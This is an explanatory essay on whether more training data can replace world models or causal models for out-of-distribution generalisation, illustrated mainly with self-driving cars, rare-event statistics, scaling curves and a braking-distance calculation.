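# Out-of-distribution generalisation: can more data replace a world model?

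## What out of distribution means, and what a world model is

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a system's ability to do well on cases that differ in kind from those it learned from. It matters because people rarely use a machine-learning system under exactly the conditions its training data came from. A driving program trained in Phoenix may have to drive in Boston, and a program trained on one hospital's scans may have to read another's. One remedy is to collect more data, and more varied data, until little remains unfamiliar. The other is a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop, including under actions nobody has yet tried. Whether more data can replace a world model is disputed, partly because "out of distribution" and "world model" each have several meanings.

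### Learning from examples

Take a program that must decide from a camera image whether a car should brake. Its designers collect pairs: an image $x$ and the right answer $y$. The program is a function $f$ with a large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values little by little until $f(x)$ comes close to $y$ on the collected pairs. The designers care about error on new pairs, though. Write $P$ for the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different cases turn up in the data. The quantity they want to make small is the expected error

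$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. Nobody knows $P$, so training reduces the average penalty over the pairs in hand. If those pairs are independent draws from $P$, a large sample gives an average close to the true expectation, for the same reason that a large random poll comes close to the election result. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, cite the strong form of this guarantee: on independent and identically distributed data, some learning methods, neural networks among them, provably converge to the lowest achievable error as the sample grows.

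The guarantee applies only to $P$. The support of a distribution is the set of cases that have any chance of appearing under it. If the system meets cases from another distribution, $Q$, that lie outside the support of $P$, its error on them can be anything. Two functions may agree on every case that $P$ can produce and disagree everywhere else, and no sample from $P$, however large, will distinguish them. The choice between them depends on the learning method's inductive bias, the assumptions that fill in what the data leave open. For example, a method that fits a straight line to a rising trend will continue it upward past the last data point, while one that copies the nearest example will continue it flat.

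For decades researchers tested in a way that hid this problem. They shuffled their data, trained on one part and tested on the rest, which measures only $R_P$. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, recall how scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Other studies from those years found that high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts that failed when the test data differed in topic, length or phrasing. Those systems are long obsolete, but testing on shuffled data still hides this kind of failure.

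### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

A case is out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. That definition covers cases that need quite different remedies, so it helps to separate them into four kinds.

A rare case is possible under the training distribution but appears rarely or never in the training data. A flooded street is a rare case for a car trained in ordinary city traffic. Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, issued a recall in 2026 after several of its cars drove into flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

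A recombined case puts known parts together in a new way. The recordings may include many school buses by day and plenty of traffic by night, but no school bus at night with its stop arm out. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built a simple laboratory version, with small hearts and large squares in training and large hearts and small squares in the test. They also point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. With ten factors of ten values each, ten pictures can show every value of every factor once, but there are ten billion combinations.

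An out-of-range case has a value beyond any in the data, such as a car approaching at 200 km/h when no car in the recordings exceeded 130. Schott and colleagues also tested such cases on more than 2,000 image models built with 17 approaches. When a property such as size lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it. A driving system with the same fault would estimate the oncoming car's speed at 130 km/h or less.

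In a changed-mechanism case, the rule that links cause to effect, or what the car observes to what it should do, is different. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) gives the example of a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The car should go, even though red ordinarily means stop. Adding another million ordinary red lights to the training data would only strengthen the wrong response, which is to stop.

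This last boundary depends on what counts as input. If the input shows the officer and the data contain enough examples of officers, the rule was always "stop at red unless an officer waves you on", and the case is merely rare. Hupkes and colleagues describe the same fix in language. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, and adding the product to the input removes the contradiction. Recording more variables can therefore turn a changed mechanism into a milder shift, but not when the change happens after the recording stops, as with a traffic law that comes into force the following year.

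### Rare cases and shifted ones

Strictly speaking, a rare case from a fixed distribution is still in distribution. Suppose one trip in a million includes a certain odd event. The event lies inside the support, so the guarantee covers it. But the guarantee concerns the average, and a system that fails on every such trip adds only a millionth to its failure rate. The chance that a sample of $n$ trips misses the event is $(1-10^{-6})^n$, or about 90 percent for 100,000 trips, 37 percent for a million and less than one in 20,000 for ten million. More data is therefore a remedy by construction, but the amount needed depends on how many times the system must see an event and how fast new kinds of odd events keep appearing.

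The public debate runs the two problems together. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that handling outliers often requires generalising beyond the space of training examples, and he remarks that people now often call this the problem of distribution shift. Elon Musk, from the opposite camp, wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity", a post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Musk's figure makes sense as an estimate of $n$ for rare cases. Marcus's argument, read literally, is about the support, and no value of $n$ answers it. Both could be right, about different cases. (Tesla has since passed 10.03 billion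 miles with its driver-assistance system engaged, and Carscoops judged unsupervised driving still not close, though miles driven and miles used in training are separate quantities.)

Distributions also change over time. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Some of those situations will be rare everywhere, but others may be rare in the old cities and routine in the new ones, which is a distribution shift. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) makes the same distinction: a data set with a few common classes and many rare ones involves a shift when the test set weights the classes differently.

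### The technical names

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. They write the joint distribution as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer given that input.

| Technical name | What changes | What stays the same | Kind of unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Nothing | $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | Rare |
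| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Recombined or out of range; also rare inputs that become common |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A rare type of object or event that becomes common |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Changed mechanism |
| Full shift | $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | Neither | Changed mechanism together with unfamiliar inputs |

Authors use these names inconsistently, so a paper's formula is a safer guide to the kind of shift it means than the name it uses. Hupkes and colleagues write "label shift" for what the table lists as concept shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes.

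Covariate shift includes both cases where the training data contain some examples like the new inputs and cases where they contain none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. If the training data include some night images, more of them will help, or the designers can give the existing ones more weight. If there are none, $p(y \mid x)$ still stays the same, but the learner can't use that fact because nothing in the data shows what $p(y \mid x)$ is for a dark image. Coverage is therefore what matters in practice, meaning the share of cases a system will meet that are similar to cases in its training data.

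### Three senses of "world model"

The term "world model" is just as loose. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it lacks a precise definition, and people use it for at least three different things.

The oldest kind of world model is one that people write by hand. Engineers express it as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where the next state of the system depends on the present state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and a random disturbance $w_t$. For a car, the state might include position, speed and the grip of the tyres. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a controller can use such an equation to compute the outcomes of many candidate sequences of actions, carry out only the first step of the best one, then measure again and repeat. Weather simulators and the rules of chess are also world models in this sense. If the equation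 for the car is right, it holds even at speeds nobody has recorded. But writing these models takes expert labour. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), describes building each simulated factory or city as slow, specialist work.

A learned dynamics model replaces the hand-written equation with a neural network. The network estimates $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next observation given the history and the current action, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability of what actually came next. Zhu separates models that take the action as an input from those that do not. A model that learns from video alone averages over whatever the people in the video happened to do. It may correctly predict that cars slow down at a junction, but it cannot compute what would happen if a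 particular car did not. Video is plentiful, but according to Zhang and colleagues, records that pair actions with outcomes are the scarcest input in the field. A learned world model therefore still needs data. It also has its own training distribution, and Zhu warns that policies trained inside such a model depend on its accuracy, particularly outside that distribution.

The third sense is the hardest to define. A network trained for some other purpose, such as predicting the next word or the next move in a game, may develop internal values that track the state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a test that uses the activations in the middle of the network. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified description of the world from those activations. The description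 counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot recover it from the raw input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that receives camera images and drives motors, where the description would be its position on a floor plan.

This test depends on what is inside a network, regardless of its accuracy. A program that looks up every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table predicts the next board perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. Their definition also covers only the present state, not the effects of actions, so a network could meet it and still be unable to predict what an untried action would do.

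A world model in any of these senses may or may not be a causal model, which states which variables cause which and so can be used to compute the effect of changing one of them. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the distinction with umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Closing them is an intervention, a change imposed from outside rather than an observed value. Similarly, cars with their wipers running take longer to stop, because rain causes both, but switching on the wipers in dry weather does not make a car take longer to stop. Including actions among a model's inputs does not guarantee that it is causal either. Drivers brake hardest when danger is near, so a model whose inputs omit the danger could learn from accurate records that hard braking leads to collisions.

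The idea is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), he gave a controller a second module, the world model, which was trained to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018 with agents that learned a compressed version of a game environment and could practise inside it. By 2026 it had become a business, and Zhang and colleagues list Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies involved, along with start-ups such as World Labs and AMI Labs, which was founded by Meta's former AI chief Yann LeCun. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, is chief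 executive of World Labs and so has a commercial interest in the technology whose promise it describes, although the brief also says that a general-purpose world model remains a research problem.

### The question in exact form

Claims about what more data will achieve usually rest on a scaling curve, a plot of error against the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation spent on training. Many such curves roughly follow a power law, $\text{error} \approx c + a\,n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly error falls as data grows. At $b = 0.5$, halving the part of the error above $c$ takes four times as much data; at $b = 0.1$, it takes about a thousand times as much. The constant $c$ is the error that more of the same data will never remove. Each curve is measured on one test distribution. A system's error on ordinary traffic can fall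 steadily while its error on recombined or out-of-range cases hardly changes, and a curve that averages over all cases will mostly reflect the ordinary traffic.

The question is for which kinds of unfamiliar case more data can replace a causal model, and how much data, computation and expert labour that would take. For a car, we must also count the accidents that happen while the data accumulate. For rare cases from a fixed distribution, more data can in principle replace the model, and the disagreement is about how much it would take. If a mechanism changed after the data ended, more of the old data cannot contain the answer, but a causal model would not predict a new traffic law either. Its advantage, if it has one, is that someone can correct the one rule that changed and keep the rest. The outcome is hardest to predict for recombined and out-of-range cases, because it depends on what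 a method assumes about cases its data don't cover. Enough data may also lead a network to form a causal model by itself, in which case data and model would not be alternatives.

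## The case that no amount of data covers every situation

Gary Marcus has argued for some thirty years that machine learning handles outliers, meaning cases unlike those in the training data, badly and that collecting more data will not fix this. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, an essay he wrote after a self-driving car got stuck in concrete, he said, "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new." One of his examples is a crash, analysed by the Wall Street Journal, in which a car came upon an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the system had not trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and could not recognise one. Marcus thinks a driver should not need such pictures, because the rule "Don't run into big things" applies whether or not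 the trailer is upright.

There are several different arguments for the claim that no amount of data covers every situation. Some, if sound, show that full coverage is impossible, while others show only that it would take a lot of resources, so each has to be assessed separately.

### The training space

Marcus gave an exact version of his claim in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), where he described each input to a neural network as a list of features with yes-or-no values. A new input lies outside what he called the training space if it has a feature value that no training example had. Otherwise it lies inside, even if its combination of values never appeared in the training data.

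Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 of them. When he trained it only on the even ones, which all end in 0, it put a 0 at the end of odd numbers too. Changing the number of units, the number of layers or the learning rate made no difference.

The cause is back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks. It changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit where the connection starts, so the connections from a unit that is always 0 in training keep their initial random values. It also adjusts the connections into each output unit independently of the other outputs, so learning to copy nine digits doesn't help the network copy the tenth. More examples of the same kind don't help. Marcus notes that a related network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on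 the thousandth. He also tried a different kind of data, training the network first to copy all numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the digits of the even ones. It still could not reverse the odd ones.

The training space can be much larger than the support, though. It includes a school bus at night with its stop arm out as long as school buses, stop arms and darkness each appear somewhere in the data, and Marcus grants that networks often generalise to such combinations. His proof concerns new feature values, which in practice means values outside the training range and kinds of object that the data never contained.

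Which values count as new also depends on how the designers encode the input, as Marcus points out. His network had a separate input and output unit for each position in the number. A present-day language model reads the number as a sequence of symbols and applies the same weights at every position, so a 1 at the end is no longer a new feature. The proof is convincing for networks that learn each connection independently, but it doesn't cover other systems that learn from data.

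Newer systems still have trouble with unfamiliar cases. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* reports that most of the leading models it tested, including reasoning models, generalised badly across small variations of simple problems, although newer models have since replaced many of these. Andreas Geiger of the University of Tübingen and his colleagues tested driving models in unfamiliar simulated scenes, with an elephant crossing the street, a playground slide in the road and a parked fire engine. The success rate fell by 22.8 percent on average, according to Futurism's *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare*. These results show that the outlier problem is real, but a gap measured at one amount of data doesn't show how it would change with a hundred times as much.

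### Counting what has not turned up

Suppose engineers record 100,000 unusual events on the road and sort them into types, and 3,000 of the types occur exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is then about 3,000 in 100,000, or 3 percent. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while working on the German Enigma ciphers.

The reason it works is short. Let type $i$ have probability $p_i$. For the next event to be new, its type must be absent from all $n$ events so far and then turn up, which has probability

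$$U_n = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n.$$

The expected number of types that occur exactly once in $n$ events is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $U_{n-1}$, which is close to $U_n$ when $n$ is large. The engineers can therefore estimate $U_n$ by counting the types they have seen exactly once and dividing by $n$, without knowing which types they have missed.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied how $U_n$ falls as $n$ grows. His very simple learner remembers the right answer to every case it has seen and fails on all others, so its error rate is exactly $U_n$. If there are $m$ equally common types, $U_n$ is about $e^{-n/m}$, and each further $2.3m$ cases cut the error tenfold. The error falls far more slowly when the types differ greatly in frequency. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the same contrast and notes that it also follows from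 another theory, in which neural networks learn separate skills in order of how often each occurs in the training data.

Many real frequencies, those of words for instance, roughly follow a power law, in which the $k$-th most common type has probability proportional to $k^{-s}$ with $s > 1$. After $n$ cases a learner has probably met the types whose probability exceeds $1/n$, which are roughly the first $n^{1/s}$. All the types beyond rank $K$ together have a probability proportional to $K^{-(s-1)}$. Putting $K = n^{1/s}$ gives

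$$U_n \propto n^{-(1-1/s)}.$$

Cutting $U_n$ tenfold requires $n$ to grow by a factor of $10^{s/(s-1)}$, which is 100 at $s = 2$ and 100,000 at $s = 1.25$.

| Cases recorded | Chance that the next is new, $s = 2$ | Chance that the next is new, $s = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 7% |
| 100 million | 0.007% | 3% |
| 10 billion | 0.0007% | 1% |

Elon Musk's estimate is also ten billion miles. If every mile held one independent event and $s$ were 1.25, about one event in ninety would still be of a new type after that distance. This is not a forecast, because $s$ depends on how finely one sorts events into types. For example, "sofa on the motorway" and "object on the motorway" give very different counts.

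Even in the right-hand column, the unseen share tends to zero. Some finite amount of data will therefore reach any rate of surprises people are willing to accept, so for a fixed world the counting argument establishes only that coverage is slow. With infinitely many types, some are always missing, so coverage is never complete. Hutter shows that the unseen share then cannot stay permanently below about $1/n$.

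That difference between finitely and infinitely many types is close to a distinction Marcus draws in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He was answering the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who had argued that general methods with more computation always end up beating built-in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as board games, whereas conversation, or fixing the air filter on Apollo 13, is open-ended. But even in a closed domain, a system does not encounter every case. Go has more positions than any program will ever encounter, yet programs beat the best human players because they treat new positions as similar to old ones in the right respects. Hutter's learner can't do that. $U_n$ measures how often something new appears, so it equals a system's failure rate only if the system fails on everything new.

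### Learning more slowly than a memoriser

Some learners do worse than Hutter's on rare cases. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) constructed an artificial example for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In their data, 90 percent of cases are of one common kind with two equally good answers, much as a driver may pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Each record of such a case shows only the answer somebody chose. The other 10 percent are rare cases, each with a single right answer, and their frequencies follow a power law. A small network learns from these data by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after every example.

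Take a rare case with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps it turns up about $pT$ times, and each time it pushes the weights it depends on in the same direction. The common case pushes the weights at random, now one way and now the other, because the recorded answer varies. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their total grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and in an input space with $d$ dimensions only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

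$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the rare case once this ratio is large enough, which takes on the order of $1/(d\,p^2)$ steps, whereas a memoriser would need about $1/p$. For the network, an event that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn, and the exponent of the learning curve is half that of plain counting. Cutting the error tenfold therefore requires 10,000 times as much data at $s = 2$ and ten billion times as much at $s = 1.25$.

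Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overstate the result when they call it a fundamental, information-theoretic limit. The data contain the information about a rare case from its first appearance, and Hutter's memoriser would use it at once. Learning is slow because of the particular training method and mixture of examples, and engineers can change the mixture by showing the network fewer common cases and more rare ones. The construction also allows the right answers for rare cases to be assigned at random, so learning one does not help the network with another. On a real road, rare cases can share a right answer, since a car should avoid hitting trailers, elephants and fire engines alike.

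Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion that merely collecting data is inefficient. The post links to an account of its product Meteor, which searches driving records for more examples of a known failure. CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026) presents the post as theoretical background to the launch of Meteor and Genario, a simulator that produces variations on such failures. According to the same report, Mobileye aims Meteor at failures that recur rather than "black swan" events, which hardly ever do. Searching for recurring failures is a sensible way to speed up learning in the tail, but it needs at least a few examples to start from.

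### Ten billion combinations

Any affordable set of recordings will miss nearly all of the ten billion combinations that ten factors with ten values each can form. Whether this matters depends on how the factors interact. Suppose a system has to predict some quantity from the ten factors, and each factor simply adds its own amount. One value of each factor can serve as the baseline, so the system needs one number for the baseline and nine for each factor, or $1 + 10 \times 9 = 91$ in all. If every pair of factors also interacts, each of the 45 pairs needs a further $9 \times 9 = 81$ numbers, and the total is 3,736. Adding an interaction for every group of three brings it to 91,216. A few thousand well-chosen recordings could fix 3,736 numbers, after which the system has an answer for all ten billion combinations. (Effects that multiply, as speed and grip do in braking distance, become additive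 once one takes logarithms.)

This argument depends entirely on the assumption about interactions. A purely additive system fails when a police officer waves cars through a red light, because the officer reverses what the light means. If all ten factors interacted in a way that no smaller group of them revealed, the data would have to include every combination. Even recordings that fit the additive rule perfectly can't rule out an exception in a combination that nobody has recorded.

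Language and images seem to have a more useful structure than either extreme, with small parts that combine into larger ones. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart studied artificial data of this sort in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025). A label expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into a few more, and so on for $L$ levels. Each level has $v$ possible symbols, and each symbol can expand by any of $m$ rules. If all rules are equally common, a deep network needs on the order of $v\,m^L$ examples to learn to recover the label. With three levels, 25 symbols, 25 rules and two parts per expansion, it needs about 390,000 examples out of some 150 billion possible inputs. The network can label the rest because it has learned the rules.

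The counting argument partly holds again when some rules are rare. If the frequencies of the rules at one level follow a power law, the error in recovering the label eventually falls with the same exponent as for Hutter's memoriser, after a long initial phase in which the network learns little. When the task is to predict the next symbol, as in language model training, the rare rules affect the details of the learning curve but not its overall slope, which depends on the hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues draw their test cases from the same grammar as the training data, so their result is about rare and recombined cases. It weakens the counting argument for those cases, where the argument looked strongest, because it shows that a long tail need not mean slow learning.

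### Proving that a system is safe

A system may handle rare cases well without anyone being able to show it. Let a car have a fatal crash with probability $p$ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. To say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, testers need a clean record so long that a car with rate $p$ would manage it at most one time in twenty:

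$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied it to driving in 2016. Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the American rate for 2024 as 1.19, which lowers the requirement to about 252 million miles. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 400 million miles, the distance over which cars with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of no more than one death.

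A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 252 million miles in about 20 months, which is expensive but clearly possible. Any kind of system would need the same mileage, including one built around a hand-written model of physics, so this requirement alone is no reason to prefer a model to data.

Testing a car in a particular situation is much harder than testing its average performance. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million trips, and regulators want evidence that the car fails in fewer than one in a thousand of those cases. They need 3,000 examples without a failure, which means about three billion trips. A simulator or a test track can supply the examples sooner, but then the evidence depends on how closely the simulator or track matches real driving. A new software version also weakens the evidence from earlier versions, unless there is reason to believe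 it is at least as safe.

All of this assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles. A clean driving record in Phoenix is evidence about how a car will drive in Boston only to the extent that the two cities present similar situations.

### What the data leave open

So far, more data has always helped at least a little, but the logical argument concerns cases where more data of the same kind would make no difference. In an example Marcus gave in 1998, 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Nearly everyone would say that 7 goes with 7. But the rule "leave even numbers alone and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the examples equally well, and gives 6. We couldn't tell which rule is right from a million more even numbers, because both rules give the same answer for every even number.

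David Wolpert generalised the point in the 1990s with his no-free-lunch theorems. He proved that all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases outside their data if every possible rule is given equal weight. This is because, for any world in which a method correctly guesses an unseen yes-or-no answer, there is another with the same data and the opposite answer.

The problem also arises in practice. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, and such models may behave quite differently in use. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) shows how wide the differences can be. Nickel took MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings in which most people have rated few of the films, and produced 100 versions of the complete table, all of limited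 complexity and all matching the known ratings almost exactly. Any two versions typically differed on the missing ratings by between 23 and 49 percent of the full range, depending on the pair, and the known ratings gave no grounds for choosing between them.

More ratings of the same sort would close the gaps very slowly. Nickel calculates that in a typical power-law system with ten million items, a randomly chosen item first appears after about $2 \times 10^{21}$ observations on average. This part of his case is an extreme form of the counting argument, because he requires good predictions for every pair of user and item, however obscure.

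Nickel reports the usual answer to Wolpert, that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which nothing learned from the past applies to anything else. In our world, rules that are simple in some sense tend to keep working, and a method that prefers them does better than one that does not. Nickel restricts the argument to fairly simple worlds and still finds the data insufficient, but he treats all the simple worlds that fit the data as equally likely. A real learning method has an inductive bias that selects one of them, and that choice may be a good one.

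Marcus accepted this in 1998, writing that no learner is entirely free of bias and that his network's answer for odd numbers was a perfectly reasonable induction that merely differed from the human one. So the logical argument cannot favour people over networks, or causal models over data, because a causal model is itself a set of assumptions about cases nobody has observed. The dispute is then about which bias is right and where a system could get it. A different kind of data can also help. A single odd number among the examples, 7 paired with 7, rules out the rule that subtracts one. Varied data helps when it includes cases where the rival rules give different answers, but somebody has to know to collect those cases, or happen to.

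### Things that did not exist yet

The counting argument lost its force because the unseen share tends to zero in a fixed world, but the real world changes. A data set recorded in 2015 contains no rented electric scooters, and their probability in the training distribution was zero. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't account for them, because it assumes that the next case comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. On a scaling curve, failures on such things are part of the constant $c$, which more recordings of the same kind will not reduce.

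Fresh recordings will capture new kinds of situations, but only after some delay. If 1 percent of the situations a car meets in a year are of a kind that did not exist the year before, and the newest data are a month old, then about 0.08 percent of situations are of a kind the data cannot contain. Halving the delay halves that share but never brings it to zero. Marcus's example of a robotaxi in wet concrete was a rare case rather than a new one, since wet concrete is as old as road building.

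A system can handle something it has never seen if it resembles something in the training data. For example, a scooter looks and moves somewhat like a bicycle, so a self-driving car that gives it as much room as a bicycle will usually do the right thing. But a new traffic law may not resemble anything in the training data.

The claim that no amount of data is enough is therefore correct for recordings made before the thing in question existed, for data used without any assumptions about cases outside their support, and for the type of network that Marcus analysed in 1998. In the first two cases, the data don't determine the answer, though a system might still get it right. The counting, combination and verification arguments, like Mobileye's model, support only the weaker claim that the amount of data needed is very large. At $s = 1.25$, that model would raise the requirement from one million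 miles to $10^{16}$ miles for a single tenfold improvement, which is about 3,000 years of all the driving in the United States.

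## The case that a model of causes can replace missing experience

When the data don't settle a case, a system needs some other basis for its answer, such as a model of causes. Engineers who know what determines a car's stopping distance can calculate it for a speed at which nobody has tested the car. The best-known advocate of such models is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers "beyond reach of associational learning systems", meaning systems that learn only which things tend to occur together. He says that all seven have already been accomplished with causal models.

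Yann LeCun also thinks that more data of the same kind will not be enough. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He and Pearl disagree about where the model should come from. In Pearl's method, people write down which variables influence which, based on their knowledge of the subject, and then use data to estimate the size of those influences. LeCun wants a system to learn its own model, partly by watching and partly by acting and observing the consequences. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, takes a middle position. He argues that people begin life with a rough grasp of objects and forces, like the physics engine of a video game, and that machines should start with something similar and learn the rest.

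LeCun criticises the kind of data machines get and what they do with it, rather than the amount. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky reports LeCun's comparison of a language model with a four-year-old. The model trains on text that a person would need half a million years to read, yet the child, awake for only about 16,000 hours, has taken in a comparable amount of data through the eyes. Pearl makes the stronger claim that for some questions no amount of passively recorded data is enough.

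### Stopping a car at 120 km/h

Suppose engineers measure how far a car travels on a dry road once its brakes are fully on. It takes 5.06 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 20.23 metres from 60 km/h. They want to predict the distance from 120 km/h, which is outside the range they measured. A straight line and an exponential curve can both fit the two measurements exactly, but the line predicts about 51 metres and the curve predicts about 324 metres.

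Physics gives a reason to choose a different curve. A car of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Friction between the tyres and the road removes that energy with a force of $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ measures the grip and $g$ is the strength of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car stops after a distance $d$ at which friction has removed all of it:

$$\tfrac12 m v^2 = \mu m g\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

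With $\mu = 0.7$, the formula matches both measurements and gives about 81 metres at 120 km/h. A car that began braking 51 metres before an obstacle, the distance given by the straight line, would hit it at more than 70 km/h.

On ice, only $\mu$ changes. If it falls to 0.1, the car needs about 142 metres to stop from 60 km/h. A single braking test on a new surface is enough to estimate $\mu$, and the formula then gives the stopping distance from any speed on that surface. With the formula, engineers can fill in a table of ten speeds and ten surfaces from ten measurements instead of 100. The mass cancels, so they don't have to repeat the tests with more passengers.

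A flexible learning method could also have found 81 metres if it had a few more measurements below 60 km/h, enough to show the curvature, and happened to fit a quadratic. But the reason to expect the same curve at 120 km/h is that energy and friction work the same way at both speeds. Traditional weather forecasting relies on its equations for the same kind of reason.

The formula fails on a flooded road, where a tyre at high speed can ride up on a film of water and lose contact with the surface. With the old $\mu$, the formula still gives 81 metres at 120 km/h, but the car will slide much further. A lower constant doesn't fix this, because grip now depends on the speed, the depth of the water and the tread of the tyre. Somebody who knows about the water film can add an equation for this missing mechanism, but nothing in the formula shows that one is needed. A system trained on many recordings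 of flooded roads might do better.

The calculation also needed more than a list of causes. A diagram in Pearl's style would show arrows from speed and grip to stopping distance, but the arrows alone aren't enough to calculate the 81 metres. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in his review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), where he writes that the models in Pearl's book are "if-then" statements about the directions of arrows, while statistics and machine learning deal with "how much". A system needs the equation for out-of-range cases. Diagrams instead help with working out what a change will leave intact.

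### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. The first, *seeing*, is about which things occur together, and is written $P(y \mid x)$. The second, *doing*, is about the effect of an intervention, and is written $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ when somebody sets $x$. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the examples of asking what a symptom reveals about a disease (seeing) and whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache (doing).

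Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, applies the distinction to self-driving cars. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how a particular car's risk changes when visibility gets worse. The two can differ because some people slow down in fog and others stay at home, so the records mix the effect of fog with the effect of who is driving and how.

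*Imagining* is about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a car brakes from 60 km/h with a pedestrian crossing 50 metres ahead and slides for 70 metres. Would it have stopped in time from 40 km/h? No recording of that event could exist, but the formula can give an answer. The length of the slide implies that $\mu$ on that road was about 0.2. With the same $\mu$ and a speed of 40 km/h, the formula gives 31 metres, so the car would have stopped in time.

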